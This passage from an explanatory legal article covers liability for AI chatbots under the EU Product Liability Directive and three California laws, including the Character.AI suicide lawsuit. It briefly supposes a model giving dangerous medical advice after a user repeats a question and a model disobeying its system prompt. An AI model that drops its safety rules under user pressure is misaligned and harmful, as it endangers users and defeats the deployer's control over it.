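EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and it explicitly includes software, including AI systems. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must normally show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The harm can be physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, or damage to private property or data.

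A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how people can foreseeably use it. The safety prompt is part of the finished chatbot, so it could help the manufacturer show that the product was reasonably safe. But manufacturers can expect users to argue with chatbots. If the model gave dangerous medical advice after a user repeated the question, a rule against such advice would be a weak defence, and a record of realistic tests would be a better one. No court has yet applied the new rules to a system prompt.

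The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts a fine-tune for free should be safe from these claims. A company that builds the fine-tune into a commercial product is responsible for the result and can't pass the claim on to the hobbyist. This gives companies a strong reason to test free models before using them.

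Commercial publishers' liability is less certain. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, but can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the finished product's design. If a publisher had warned that its model follows the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, and a deployer relied on a prompt anyway, the publisher could argue that the deployer's design was at fault. Disclosure would therefore protect publishers as well as inform deployers. It is still unclear whether weights on their own count as software under the Directive, or when a company that gives them away to promote its paid services is acting commercially.

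Model cards often state, as Dolphin's do, that the user is responsible for whatever the model produces. This statement can warn a deployer and may matter in a dispute between two businesses. But where the Directive applies, a manufacturer can't use a contract term to escape liability to an injured person.

### US law so far puts most duties on the company that runs the chatbot

California has two AI laws that affect different ends of the supply chain. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and the largest of them must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Models that a small business can run on its own hardware are well below the threshold, and the law doesn't address how well a model follows its system prompt.

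The other law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. A company that offers one must have a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users at risk to a crisis service. The company must publish details of the protocol, and people injured by a violation can sue. A safety prompt could be part of the protocol, but these conversations can be long and emotional, so a company that relied on a prompt alone would be taking a serious risk with its users. The law places these duties on the chatbot's operator, not the publisher of the underlying model.

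A third California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A deployer therefore couldn't avoid responsibility just by showing that the model had disobeyed its system prompt. It could still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. Because the law also covers people who modify AI, fine-tuners could face claims too.

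US courts have only begun to consider how responsibility divides between the maker of a model and the maker of a chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of the app's language model, because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in building the model into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether either company was liable. A publisher that only posts weights for download has a much weaker connection to the finished product than Google allegedly had.
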